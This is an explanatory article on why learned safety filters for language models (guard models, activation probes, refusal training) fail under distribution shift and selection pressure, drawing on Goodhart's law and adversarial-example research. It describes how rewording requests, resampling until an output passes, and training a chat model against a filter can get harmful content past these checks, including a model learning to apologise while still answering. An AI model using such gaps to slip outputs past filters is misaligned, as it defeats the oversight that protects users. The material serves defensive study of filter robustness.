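# Why learned safety filters fail under small changes in their inputs

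## What a safety filter is and what counts as a small shift

A safety filter is a learned component of an AI system meant to stop harmful inputs or outputs. Most current filters protect large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Developers train a filter by collecting examples, labeling each one harmful or benign, and adjusting the filter's parameters until its classifications match the labels. They then use it on new inputs. These often differ only modestly from the examples, but the filter's error rate can still rise sharply. The three kinds of filter are guard models, activation probes, and refusals that developers train into the language model itself.

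### Guard models, activation probes and refusal training

A guard model is a separate language model that labels a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) described an influential early one from Meta in *Llama Guard*. They further trained Llama 2, a general model with seven billion parameters, on three quarters of a collection of 13,997 prompts with replies, and kept the rest for testing. The prompts came from Anthropic's data on harmlessness, an in-house Llama model wrote the replies, and Meta's red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) labelled both. Llama Guard reads a written list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the text violates. A language model assigns a probability to every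 possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and Llama Guard uses the probability of the verdict's first token as its score.

Later guard models follow the same plan with more data. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) used over 1.19 million examples and added a third label, "controversial", for text that is safe under some policies and unsafe under others.

An activation probe is much smaller. It is a classifier whose input is a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token as it processes a text. In the simplest version the score is σ(w·x + b), where x is the hidden state averaged over the text, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label.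 A probe adds very little work because the monitored model has to compute its hidden states anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they estimate that these need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model doing the same job. Even the comparatively large probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) had 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the number in the monitored model.

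A probe takes little compute, but unlike a guard model, it depends on the model it monitors. Its weights fit that model's hidden states, so if the developer replaces the model, the probe receives different numbers for the same prompt. Shire and Kim (2026) studied this case in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, without adding a separate component. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining. Its input is the whole conversation, and its output is its reply. The reward can come from another filter. The Qwen Team, for example, used its guard model's verdicts as the feedback signal when training a chat model to be safer. A model trained this way may well learn the guard model's mistakes. Kramár and colleagues concluded that current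 refusal training techniques are not robust enough to suffice without a monitor, so they added probes.

### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

Guard models and probes give each input a score, and the filter flags the input if its score is at or above a threshold that someone has to choose. The table shows a made-up example with ten prompts, five harmful and five benign, ordered by score.

| Prompt | True label | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
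|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fake bank email that will collect passwords | harmful | 0.96 | flagged |
| Help me get into my neighbour's email account | harmful | 0.88 | flagged |
| Why do people fall for fake bank emails? | benign | 0.71 | flagged (false positive) |
| Write a program that secretly records my colleague's typing | harmful | 0.64 | flagged |
| How do I get past the alarm of the shop next door? | harmful | 0.55 | flagged |
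| How do I kill a process in Linux? | benign | 0.42 | passed |
| Write a story in which a hacker recites working ransomware | harmful | 0.30 | passed (false negative) |
| How do I reset the password of my own router? | benign | 0.22 | passed |
| Summarise the history of the door lock | benign | 0.09 | passed |
| Give me a recipe for lentil soup | benign | 0.03 | passed |

The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the filter flags, here one in five, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses, also 20% here. The pair of rates at a given threshold is the operating point. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would remove the false alarm but let three of the five harmful prompts through, for an operating point of 0% and 60%. Lowering it to 0.25 would catch every harmful prompt but flag two of the five benign ones, for an operating point of 40% and 0%.

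AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. The table contains 25 pairs of harmful and benign prompts. The harmful prompts at 0.96 and 0.88 each outscore all five benign ones, those at 0.64 and 0.55 each outscore four, and the one at 0.30 outscores three, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would stay the same because the order would not change. But the highest score would be 0.48, so a filter with its threshold still at 0.5 would flag nothing.

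Choosing an operating point means judging which mistakes are worse. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data (examples set aside for such choices). They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack a weight of 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question that resembles an attack a weight of 2. Shire and Kim instead set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign prompts. Qwen3Guard has three labels and two operating points, because a deployer can count "controversial" text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Which mode works better depends on the benchmark. On ToxicChat prompts, the largest model's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful inputs caught, was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, it was 91.4 in strict mode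 and 76.0 in loose mode.

A refusal-trained model can also make errors, either by declining a benign request or by complying with a harmful one. But it outputs a reply rather than a score, so the deployer has no threshold to adjust. To change how often the model makes each error, the deployer usually has to change its instructions or retrain it.

### The assumption behind a test result

Developers normally estimate these rates on examples they kept out of training. Inan and colleagues split their labelled data at random, using three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. With a random split, the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, in the same proportions, so the measured rates also apply to new examples from that source. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the number of test examples. With 1,000 benign test prompts and a true false positive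 rate of 1%, the measured rate will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true rate.

Let x be an input, y its correct label, and P(x, y) the probability of meeting x and y together. The assumption is that P(x, y) is the same in testing and in deployment. The test cannot check this, because the deployment inputs do not exist yet. Formal guarantees depend on this assumption as much as informal confidence does. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a work on certifying systems that act only on predictions they are confident in, states that each of its guarantees covers only the distribution used for certification.

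Some developers deliberately test a filter on data that differs from its training data, to get a more realistic estimate of its performance. Kramár and colleagues used nine test sets, all different from the training data. Four of them (two of very long prompts and two of disguised attacks) had no counterpart in training. Such tests give stronger evidence than a random split, but they cover only a few differences that their designers thought of, so they don't guarantee that the filter will handle others.

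According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers select filters by their test scores, which makes those scores a target.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs developers used to train and test a filter and the inputs it receives in use. Inputs unlike the training examples are called out-of-distribution. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels, changes.

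In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but P(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. For a safety filter, the change is usually new phrasing. A filter might be trained on blunt requests for malware, and then users start putting the same requests, which are just as harmful, inside short stories. A filter that had learned exactly what makes a request harmful would be unaffected, but one that had learned a rule accurate only for blunt requests may fail, and testing it on blunt requests would not reveal the problem. A probe takes a model's hidden states as input, so replacing the model has a similar effect even when what users write doesn't change.

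In label shift, the proportions of harmful and benign inputs, P(y), change while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, a larger share of the traffic may be harmful. Pure label shift doesn't change the false positive rate, the false negative rate or the AUROC, because these depend only on how the filter behaves within each class, but it does change the number of errors of each kind. If a filter with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, it catches 90 harmful prompts, misses 10 and flags 99 benign ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 are harmful, it catches 900, misses 100 and flags 90 benign ones.

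The proportions in the training data matter as well. A little under half of Llama Guard's training prompts were harmful, a far higher share than one would expect in the ordinary traffic of a chat assistant. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples in training made its model more permissive on borderline cases. (Its account of the next step pairs extra safe examples with the stricter model, which contradicts this, so the dependence on proportions is better established than its direction.)

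Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the correct label for the same input changes. For safety filters, this mostly happens when someone changes the policy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested it by adding a clause to a written policy. Under the new clause, an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request is a violation even if the reply contains nothing explicitly harmful. Two of the three classifiers tested had no training on that clause. On one dataset, their detection rate was about twelve percentage points lower for violations of the new clause than for violations of their original clauses. The third, WildGuard, had been trained on the clause and caught 91% of the violations there.

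Guard models such as Llama Guard partly address this problem, because a deployer can write the new policy into the prompt. Inan and colleagues reported that this worked without further training, but *SingGuard* (2026) argues that guard models often learn shortcuts from surface patterns to fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt may not change their judgements.

Of the three, concept shift is the hardest to notice from outside, since the inputs can look exactly as they did before. *Available Guardrails* compares ways to correct for label shift and concept shift. When out-of-scope queries rose to 30% of traffic, a label shift, the precision of the old policy (the share of its accepted predictions that were correct) fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to the new proportions restored it to 0.935, though the system then acted on only 45.5% of queries. Under concept shift, where the labels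 changed but the inputs did not, reweighting could not help because there was no change in the inputs to correct for. Recalibrating with fresh labels helped at a shift severity of 5% but reduced coverage by about half, and at 10% the recalibrated system acted on no queries.

Real changes usually combine several types. A new kind of attack brings new phrasing and more harmful traffic, and often leads to a policy revision soon after.

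### Three meanings of "small"

People call a shift small for largely unrelated reasons. In the oldest usage, it is a small edit to one input, such as a few changed characters or a change to each pixel too slight to notice. Its size is the distance between the original input and the edited one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by search, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Because the search tries many changes and keeps one that works, it can find such an example even for a filter that almost never fails on random changes of the same size.

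A shift can also be small because only a small share of the traffic is new. The new inputs may be wholly unfamiliar, but the average error rate hides the filter's failures on them. If the filter misses 10% of familiar attacks and every attack of a new kind, and the new kind makes up 2% of all attacks, the overall false negative rate rises only from 10% to 11.8%. Sandoval and Topcu simulated this by feeding a new category of harm into clean traffic at a slowly rising rate. Their monitor raised the alarm in every run, but by then the new material had reached a median of 11.5% of the traffic.

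Finally, a change can be small in the sense that a person would consider it irrelevant to whether the input is harmful. Examples are rewording a sentence and placing an unchanged request inside a long document. Such a change may be a very large edit, since a paraphrase can replace every word, while inserting the single word "not" is a tiny edit that may reverse the correct verdict. A proof that a filter withstands small edits is therefore little evidence that it withstands paraphrases, and a low average error is little evidence that it withstands either.

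*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a study of how guard models respond to paraphrase, gives an example of an irrelevant change. A guard model scored two refusals by an assistant for safety. In this case a high score means safe, and anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." received 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." received 0.41. The guard model's task was to judge the reply, and both replies decline, though the second arguably hints at what the user had asked for.

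## Why good test results do not carry over: selection on an imperfect measure

A filter can do worse in use than in testing because the inputs have changed, or because people or programs choose inputs, outputs or filters by their scores. If the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the filter, the damage is limited, although the limit is loose for a filter with a very low error rate. Selection by score can do more damage because it tends to pick out the cases in which the score is wrong.

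### How far a shift alone can raise the error rate

Let P be the distribution of labelled inputs in testing and Q their distribution in deployment. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of labelled inputs. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The cases that a filter gets wrong form one such set, E. The filter's error rate is P(E) in testing and Q(E) in deployment, and these can't differ by more than the largest gap over all sets, so

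Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q).

This holds for any filter, however it works. If P and Q cover only harmful inputs, the bound limits the false negative rate.

The bound adds the total variation distance to the tested error rate, so it is weak for rare failures. Suppose a filter misses 0.08% of harmful inputs in testing. In deployment, 1% of harmful inputs are of a new kind that it misses half the time. The false negative rate becomes 0.99 × 0.08% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 0.58%, roughly seven times the tested rate. The distance here is at most 0.01, so the bound allows a rate of up to 1.08%, more than thirteen times the tested rate. The same shift would raise the miss rate of a filter that misses 20% of harmful inputs to only 20.3%, which would probably go unnoticed.

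To guarantee that the 0.08% rate at most doubles, a developer would have to show that the distance is no more than 0.0008. This is infeasible in practice, because a new kind of attack that makes up 0.08% of harmful inputs appears, on average, less than once in a sample of 1,000 harmful inputs.

### The measure, the goal and the discrepancy

Goodhart's law goes back to a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. In the usual mathematical model, each candidate has a true value G, which is the goal, and a measured value M = G + ξ, which is the proxy, where ξ is the discrepancy between them. The candidates might be filters, where M is the test score and G is the performance in use, or a chat model's possible replies, where M is a guard model's safety score and G is the reply's actual safety. Someone picks candidates with a high M in the hope of getting a high G.

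The simplest case has G and ξ independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero. The covariance of G and M is then Var(G), and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(ξ). Let b be the first divided by the second. The remainder G − bM has zero covariance with M, and for jointly normal variables this makes the two independent. Knowing M therefore tells us nothing about the remainder, whose mean stays at zero, and

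E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

If the variance of the discrepancy is a quarter of the variance of the goal, b is 0.8, and a candidate that scores 10 points above average has an expected goal value 8 points above average. If the variances are equal, the expected goal value is 5 points above average. The winner is therefore worse, on average, than its score suggests, but a higher score still means a higher expected goal value, so selecting more strictly still helps.

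This reassuring result depends on the normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, kept the independence assumption and studied the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring share α of candidates. They found that how this correlation changes as α shrinks depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly the probability of very large discrepancies falls off.

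If ξ is normally distributed, the correlation fades extremely slowly as α shrinks. Let ε be the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G. The measure stays useful roughly as long as α is above exp(−1/(2ε²)). For ε = 0.1, this threshold is about 2 × 10⁻²², which is stricter than any real selection process.

If ξ is exponential and the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising the threshold on M increases the expected goal only up to a point. Once an exponential variable passes a level, it exceeds that level by the same amount on average, however high the level is. Beyond that point, a stricter threshold therefore selects only for a larger ξ.

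A discrepancy ξ with a power-law distribution, whose density falls like x^−β, is worse because its expected excess over a level grows with that level. A candidate with goal g reaches a threshold m only if its discrepancy is at least m − g. Among candidates with that goal that reach the threshold, the average overshoot is (m − g)/(β − 2). This overshoot is larger when g is lower, so the highest scores tend to belong to poor candidates. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal first rises, then falls sharply, and ends at the average for candidates chosen at random.

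El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb for thick-tailed discrepancies: selection may become harmful once the fraction of candidates kept, α, falls below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the measure M and the goal G over all candidates. This limit is about half the candidates when ρ = 0.9 and 14% when ρ = 0.99. A developer who trains a hundred versions of a filter and keeps the best is picking the top 1%, which is safe under this rule only if the correlation is at least about 0.99995. The rule is rough. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the harm begins only under much stricter selection, and if the goal's tail is thicker than the discrepancy's, the measure works better as selection gets stricter.

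Independence is a strong assumption for a safety filter, because its errors are usually larger on some kinds of input than on others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which ξ has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, but a thicker tail where G is lower. In that case, the expected value of G falls without limit as selection on M becomes stricter. If a guard model gives erratic scores to replies in a language it has rarely seen, the replies with the very best safety scores will come disproportionately from that language. If harmful replies get the most erratic scores, many of those top-scoring replies will be harmful.

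El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how strongly users grow attached to what they have already watched. Across 100,000 candidate settings, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any setting was 56,539. The researchers call the simulation only suggestive.

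*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) does not assume that G and ξ are independent. If they are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal among candidates scoring above m approaches m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) as m grows. With c = 0 this is the ratio derived above. The paper assumes that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, so dependence changes the slope but the expected goal still grows with m. Without that assumption the slope can be negative, as when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, which give −0.25. But M and G are then negatively correlated across all candidates, and an ordinary test would reveal this before any selection.

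In their second case, the goal is exponentially distributed, and the discrepancy ξ is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is small. The expected goal falls to zero, the lowest value it can take, and it falls faster when the tail of ξ is thinner, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. Tail thickness alone therefore doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

The two papers use "weak" and "strong" differently. For El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Goodhart's law is strong if selection makes things worse. For Majka and El-Mhamdi, it is strong only if the goal goes to its minimum, and benign if the correlation vanishes while the goal still goes to its maximum. The table's last column applies their definitions to all four cases.

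| Goal and discrepancy | Expected goal under ever stricter selection | Term in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Category as defined by Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | keeps rising | very weak | benign |
| Uniform goal, exponential discrepancy, independent | levels off below the maximum | weak | weak |
| Uniform goal, power-law discrepancy, independent | rises, then falls back to the average | strong | weak |
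| Exponential goal, heavy-tailed discrepancy that is larger where the goal is smaller | falls to the minimum | not covered | strong |

None of this shows which row describes a given filter. To find out, we would have to measure the filter's largest errors, which are the hardest to measure because they are rare.

### Resampling until the filter passes an output

Selection can happen without an attacker or a graded score. Consider a system that generates replies until one passes a filter. Suppose that the filter misses 0.1% of harmful replies and that, for some prompt, the system generates only harmful ones. The probability that one gets through within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Within 3,000 attempts, it is 95%. If nothing limits the number of attempts, a harmful reply will eventually get through, and the miss rate only affects how long that takes.

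The effect is milder when the generator also produces benign outputs, because one of those usually passes first. Suppose 90% of draws are harmful, and the filter misses 0.1% of harmful outputs and blocks 1% of benign ones. On a single draw, the chance that a harmful output passes is 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.09%. If the generator retries until an output passes, the chance that this output is harmful is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.099), or about 0.9%, which is ten times as high. With the same filter error rates, that chance rises to about 9% if 99% of draws are harmful.

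This arithmetic assumes the draws are independent, but replies to the same prompt resemble each other, so a filter that catches one will often catch most of the rest. This lowers the average chance, over many prompts, that at least one gets through, but it concentrates the failures on the prompts where the filter is weak.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can destroy the relationship between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

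In the regressional form, the normal case worked out above, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Suppose a developer tests 50 filters on 1,000 harmful prompts, and all of them have a true false negative rate of 5%. By luck alone, the best will show a rate of about 3.5%. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. They note that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls extreme scores back towards typical values, removes the predictable disappointment. This correction doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice. For a filter, a simpler remedy is to measure the winner again on fresh examples from the same source.

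In the extremal form, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A chat model trained lightly to score well on a guard model might become more polite. Trained much harder, it might produce text unlike anything in the guard model's training data, for which the safety score means little. Fresh examples from the same source as that data won't reveal the problem, since they contain no such text. Demski and Garrabrant find this form especially worrying because weak optimisation may give no warning of it.

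Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial remedy called quantilization, in which the system draws at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a distribution that its designers trust, instead of taking the highest-scoring option. If the proxy's average error over that distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the error is in the options that were kept. Drawing from the top 10% multiplies the average error by at most ten, and drawing from the top 1% by at most a hundred. The method still needs a trusted distribution and a reliable estimate of c, and Demski and Garrabrant don't claim to know where either would come from.

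Causal failures arise when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no more informative. Similarly, a filter might learn that safe replies often contain an apology. A chat model trained against that filter could then learn to apologise and still answer the harmful question.

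In the adversarial form, an agent pursues its own goals. For example, a user rewords a forbidden request until the filter lets it through. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this form out of its experiments because it considered the models of 2022 too weak to carry out such strategies. It warned that its results might not hold for models that could carry them out.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, the forms appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation gets stronger, so fixing an early one is little evidence that the later ones are fixed. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about regressional failure. The first objection is relevant to safety filters because a user who rewords a request is an adversary,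 but the rewording may work for an extremal reason (the filter has never seen such phrasing) or a causal one (it relied on a word that has been removed), and the repair depends on which. The regressional form is worth keeping separate because it is the only one that a second test on the same kind of data can detect.

### Low test error and large regret

Reinforcement learning applies selection to the generator itself. A developer trains a reward model to predict how good an output is, then trains the chat model (the policy) to produce outputs with a high predicted reward. A safety filter can serve as the reward model, as Qwen3Guard did.

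*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, proves two results about the regret of a policy optimised for a learned reward model. Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best possible policy. The first result is that if the reward model's average error on test data is sufficiently low, the regret has to be low even in the worst case. The second is that, for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model achieves that error but the policy optimised for it still has large regret. The paper calls this an error-regret mismatch.

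The two results are compatible because "sufficiently low" depends on the rarest case in the data, as Lukas (2025), one of the paper's authors, explains in a summary with the same title. The guarantee requires every possible action in every situation to have some probability in the data, and the lower the smallest of those probabilities, the lower the error must be. Suppose a certain style of harmful reply makes up one in a million training examples, and the reward model, on a scale from 0 to 1, rates it 1 when it deserves 0. This adds only 0.000001 to the average error, but a policy that maximises the predicted reward may write every reply in that style. Lukas gives the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.

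The total variation distance between the test data and the optimised policy's outputs is close to 1, its maximum, so the earlier bound no longer rules anything out. The optimisation itself caused this shift, moving the policy towards these outputs because the reward model was wrong about them.

More data doesn't always solve the problem. If there are n harmful styles with no overlap, at least one of them makes up at most 1/n of the examples in any dataset. With enough styles, every dataset covers some style so thinly that the mismatch can occur. Developers who train on human preferences usually add a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour, but the paper shows that the mismatch can still occur if, for every prompt, the original model gives a sufficiently low probability to some bad reply. Language models give almost all replies a very low probability, so this condition is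 probably easy to meet.

These are worst-case results. The proofs construct a reward model with a flaw that makes optimisation fail, but they don't estimate how often training would produce one. Lukas says that deep learning usually does better than the worst case and that it is still unknown how many observed failures the mismatch explains. The theorem does show that a low test error doesn't guarantee that optimising against the tested model is safe. The same applies when a developer trains a model against an alignment evaluation.

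### Are adversarial examples a case of Goodhart's law?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law. A classifier's output is a useful measure until someone searches for inputs that produce a particular output. They point out that this also occurs outside machine learning, since people can fool hand-written rules in the same way, and camouflage fools human eyes.

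John_Maxwell (2019) replies in *The Goodhart Game*, on the forum LessWrong, that the analogy is only an intuition pump. The usual Goodhart story involves a system that picks an input to maximise something, with no adversary. In his view, the two situations are alike in that a classifier does badly on some parts of the input space, which the familiar ideas of classification error and distribution shift already cover.

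He supports this with an example. Suppose your model is 99% accurate, mine is 99.9% accurate, and their errors are independent. I search for inputs on which the two disagree. Only your model is wrong on 0.01 × 0.999 of inputs, and only mine is wrong on 0.99 × 0.001, so your model is the wrong one in about ten of every eleven disagreements. I can find inputs that fool your model with just a slightly better classifier and no special theory of adversarial inputs. On this view, removing every adversarial example would require 100% accuracy.

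A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that Maxwell's argument also covers errors that nobody would call adversarial examples. A cat detector might mistake close-ups of the sun for cats, and a better detector would expose the error, but a picture of the sun is far from any image an attacker would start from. Maxwell answered that he counts any input someone deliberately uses to cause an error, the same broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues adopt. Gurkenglas is right under the narrower definition, which requires a slight change to an ordinary input. Maxwell's arithmetic shows that errors exist and can be found, but it doesn't explain why so many lie close to inputs that the classifier handles correctly. That depends on the geometry of high-dimensional inputs.

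Maxwell is right that searching creates no new errors, because the filter would misjudge the same inputs whether or not anyone submitted them. He is also right that a developer can't identify those inputs just by calling the problem "Goodhart".

But plain error and distribution shift don't account for how often errors will occur in use. Gilmer and colleagues address this better by considering whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If an attacker follows a fixed procedure that ignores the filter, the procedure defines a distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it, train on them and expect to do better. If the attacker's procedure depends on the filter's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to sample, since changing the filter changes the attack. Both situations are distribution shifts, but a developer who treats the second like the first will keep fitting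 the filter to outdated attacks. The resampling loop falls between the two, because the generator stays fixed but the filter's mistakes affect which outputs reach the user.

### Guard models inside and outside their benchmarks

Developers also optimize guard models for benchmarks: they compare models on the same few public datasets, often train on the training portions of those datasets, and publish whichever version scores best. The resulting scores are too high. Part of the excess is regressional, because the version that scores best is usually also one that got lucky, and retesting on a fresh sample from the same source would remove it. The rest arises because the benchmark differs from other data, and it can be measured only with data from another source.

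In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed only the rule for splitting their data into training and test sets. They pooled nine public sources of jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. When they split the pool at random, the best of several low-compute classifiers based on word and character frequencies came within one point of F1 of a fine-tuned language model with two billion parameters. When they trained on four of the sources and tested on the other five, every low-compute classifier fell below an F1 of 0.43.

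That test set was 97% harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 0.98. A score below 0.43 means that the classifiers caught no more than about 28% of the attacks. They also labeled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks benign with high confidence, so the common safeguard of sending only uncertain cases to a larger model would not catch these. Words that never occurred in training carry almost no weight in such a classifier, so it has little basis for flagging an attack written in new vocabulary.

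*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) proposes that developers routinely run this kind of test on classifiers of malicious prompts. The developer trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The developer then reports the gap between these results and those from ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

Activation probes can do considerably better on the same kind of test. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) trained probes on six of seven safety benchmarks and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each benchmark and for nine language models. The best probes that read a single layer had a pooled AUROC of 0.842, and those that combined several layers reached 0.889 to 0.898. Most of the advantage from optimising a probe's boundary was specific to the benchmarks used to optimise it. On familiar benchmarks,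 a probe that used only the average hidden states of the safe and unsafe examples scored 0.043 lower than two probes with optimised boundaries. On the unfamiliar benchmark, it tied with one of them at 0.889 and came within 0.01 of the other.

Leaving out one benchmark is still a fairly easy test if similar ones remain in training. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of probes and guard models, withheld a whole family of datasets at a time. A detector fitted only to four compliance datasets had a mean AUROC of 0.552 on seven general safety benchmarks, barely better than guessing. A detector fitted only to the safety benchmarks had a mean of 0.476 on the compliance datasets. Its AUROC was 0.784 on one of them, but 0.294 and 0.314 on the finance and law parts of another. On those parts it usually scored a violation lower than an acceptable text, so reversing its verdicts would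 have improved them. Some of this may be concept shift, because what counts as a violation in finance isn't what counts as harm in a chat.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reported that Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on public benchmarks but 33.8% accurate on 145 new prompts. Young suggested that benchmark material had leaked into the model's training data, but did not show this.

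The format of the input can matter as much as its source. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on ATBench, which contains records of AI agents using tools over many steps, and on PolicyGuardBench, where the model must judge whether behaviour violates a policy supplied with the input. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guard model | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench |
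|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | prompts and replies | 7.30 | 59.53 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | prompts and replies | 9.83 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | prompts and replies | 8.28 | 8.02 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | agent records | 71.10 | 60.64 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | policy violations | 7.05 | 87.59 |

The smaller Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 85.24 on prompts from WildGuard, a standard benchmark in the format the model was built for. The larger version did no better than the smaller one on agent records, so model size doesn't seem to be what limited performance there. Each of the two specialised models did best on the kind of input it was specialised for.

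Pham and colleagues then tried to repair the smaller Qwen3Guard. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each one as a prompt, a reply, a longer conversation, and a record of one or more agents at work. They trained the model to classify every version and to give versions of the same case similar internal representations. Its F1 rose to 66.40 on ATBench and 64.78 on PolicyGuardBench, and fell by only 0.35 points on average across eight tests in the original formats. Without the training term for similar representations, F1 on ATBench reached only 42.58, so training on the new formats accounts for part of the gain and matching the representations for much of the rest. The agent records in the training set were synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that the repaired model will handle new tools, policies or kinds of harm.

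## What adversarial examples in image classifiers explain

Researchers have studied adversarial examples mostly in image classifiers, and many of the explanations used in work on safety filters come from that research. These explanations address why so many errors lie very close to inputs that the classifier gets right. One is geometric and is based on the huge number of directions in which an image can change. Another is based on the patterns, or features, that classifiers learn to use.

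### From errors in noise to errors nearby

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) connected adversarial examples to a more ordinary weakness of image classifiers, their mistakes on pictures with added random noise.

An image is a list of n numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. Gaussian noise adds to each number an independent, normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose that a classifier gets a clean image right, and that the boundary beyond which it errs is flat and lies at distance d from the image. The errors then fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane. Let u be the direction, of length 1, that leads straight from the image to the boundary. Noise z carries the image across exactly when u·z > d. The sum u·z = u₁z₁ + … + uₙzₙ is normally distributed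 with mean zero, and its variance is σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²) = σ². If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is μ = Φ(−d/σ), so

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The number of dimensions n does not appear in this formula, but it affects the length of the noise, which is typically about σ√n.

If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1, with brightness running from 0 to 1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. A typical noisy copy is therefore roughly 167 times farther away than the nearest error. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 alters each number by 0.0006, less than a sixth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.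 In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the error.

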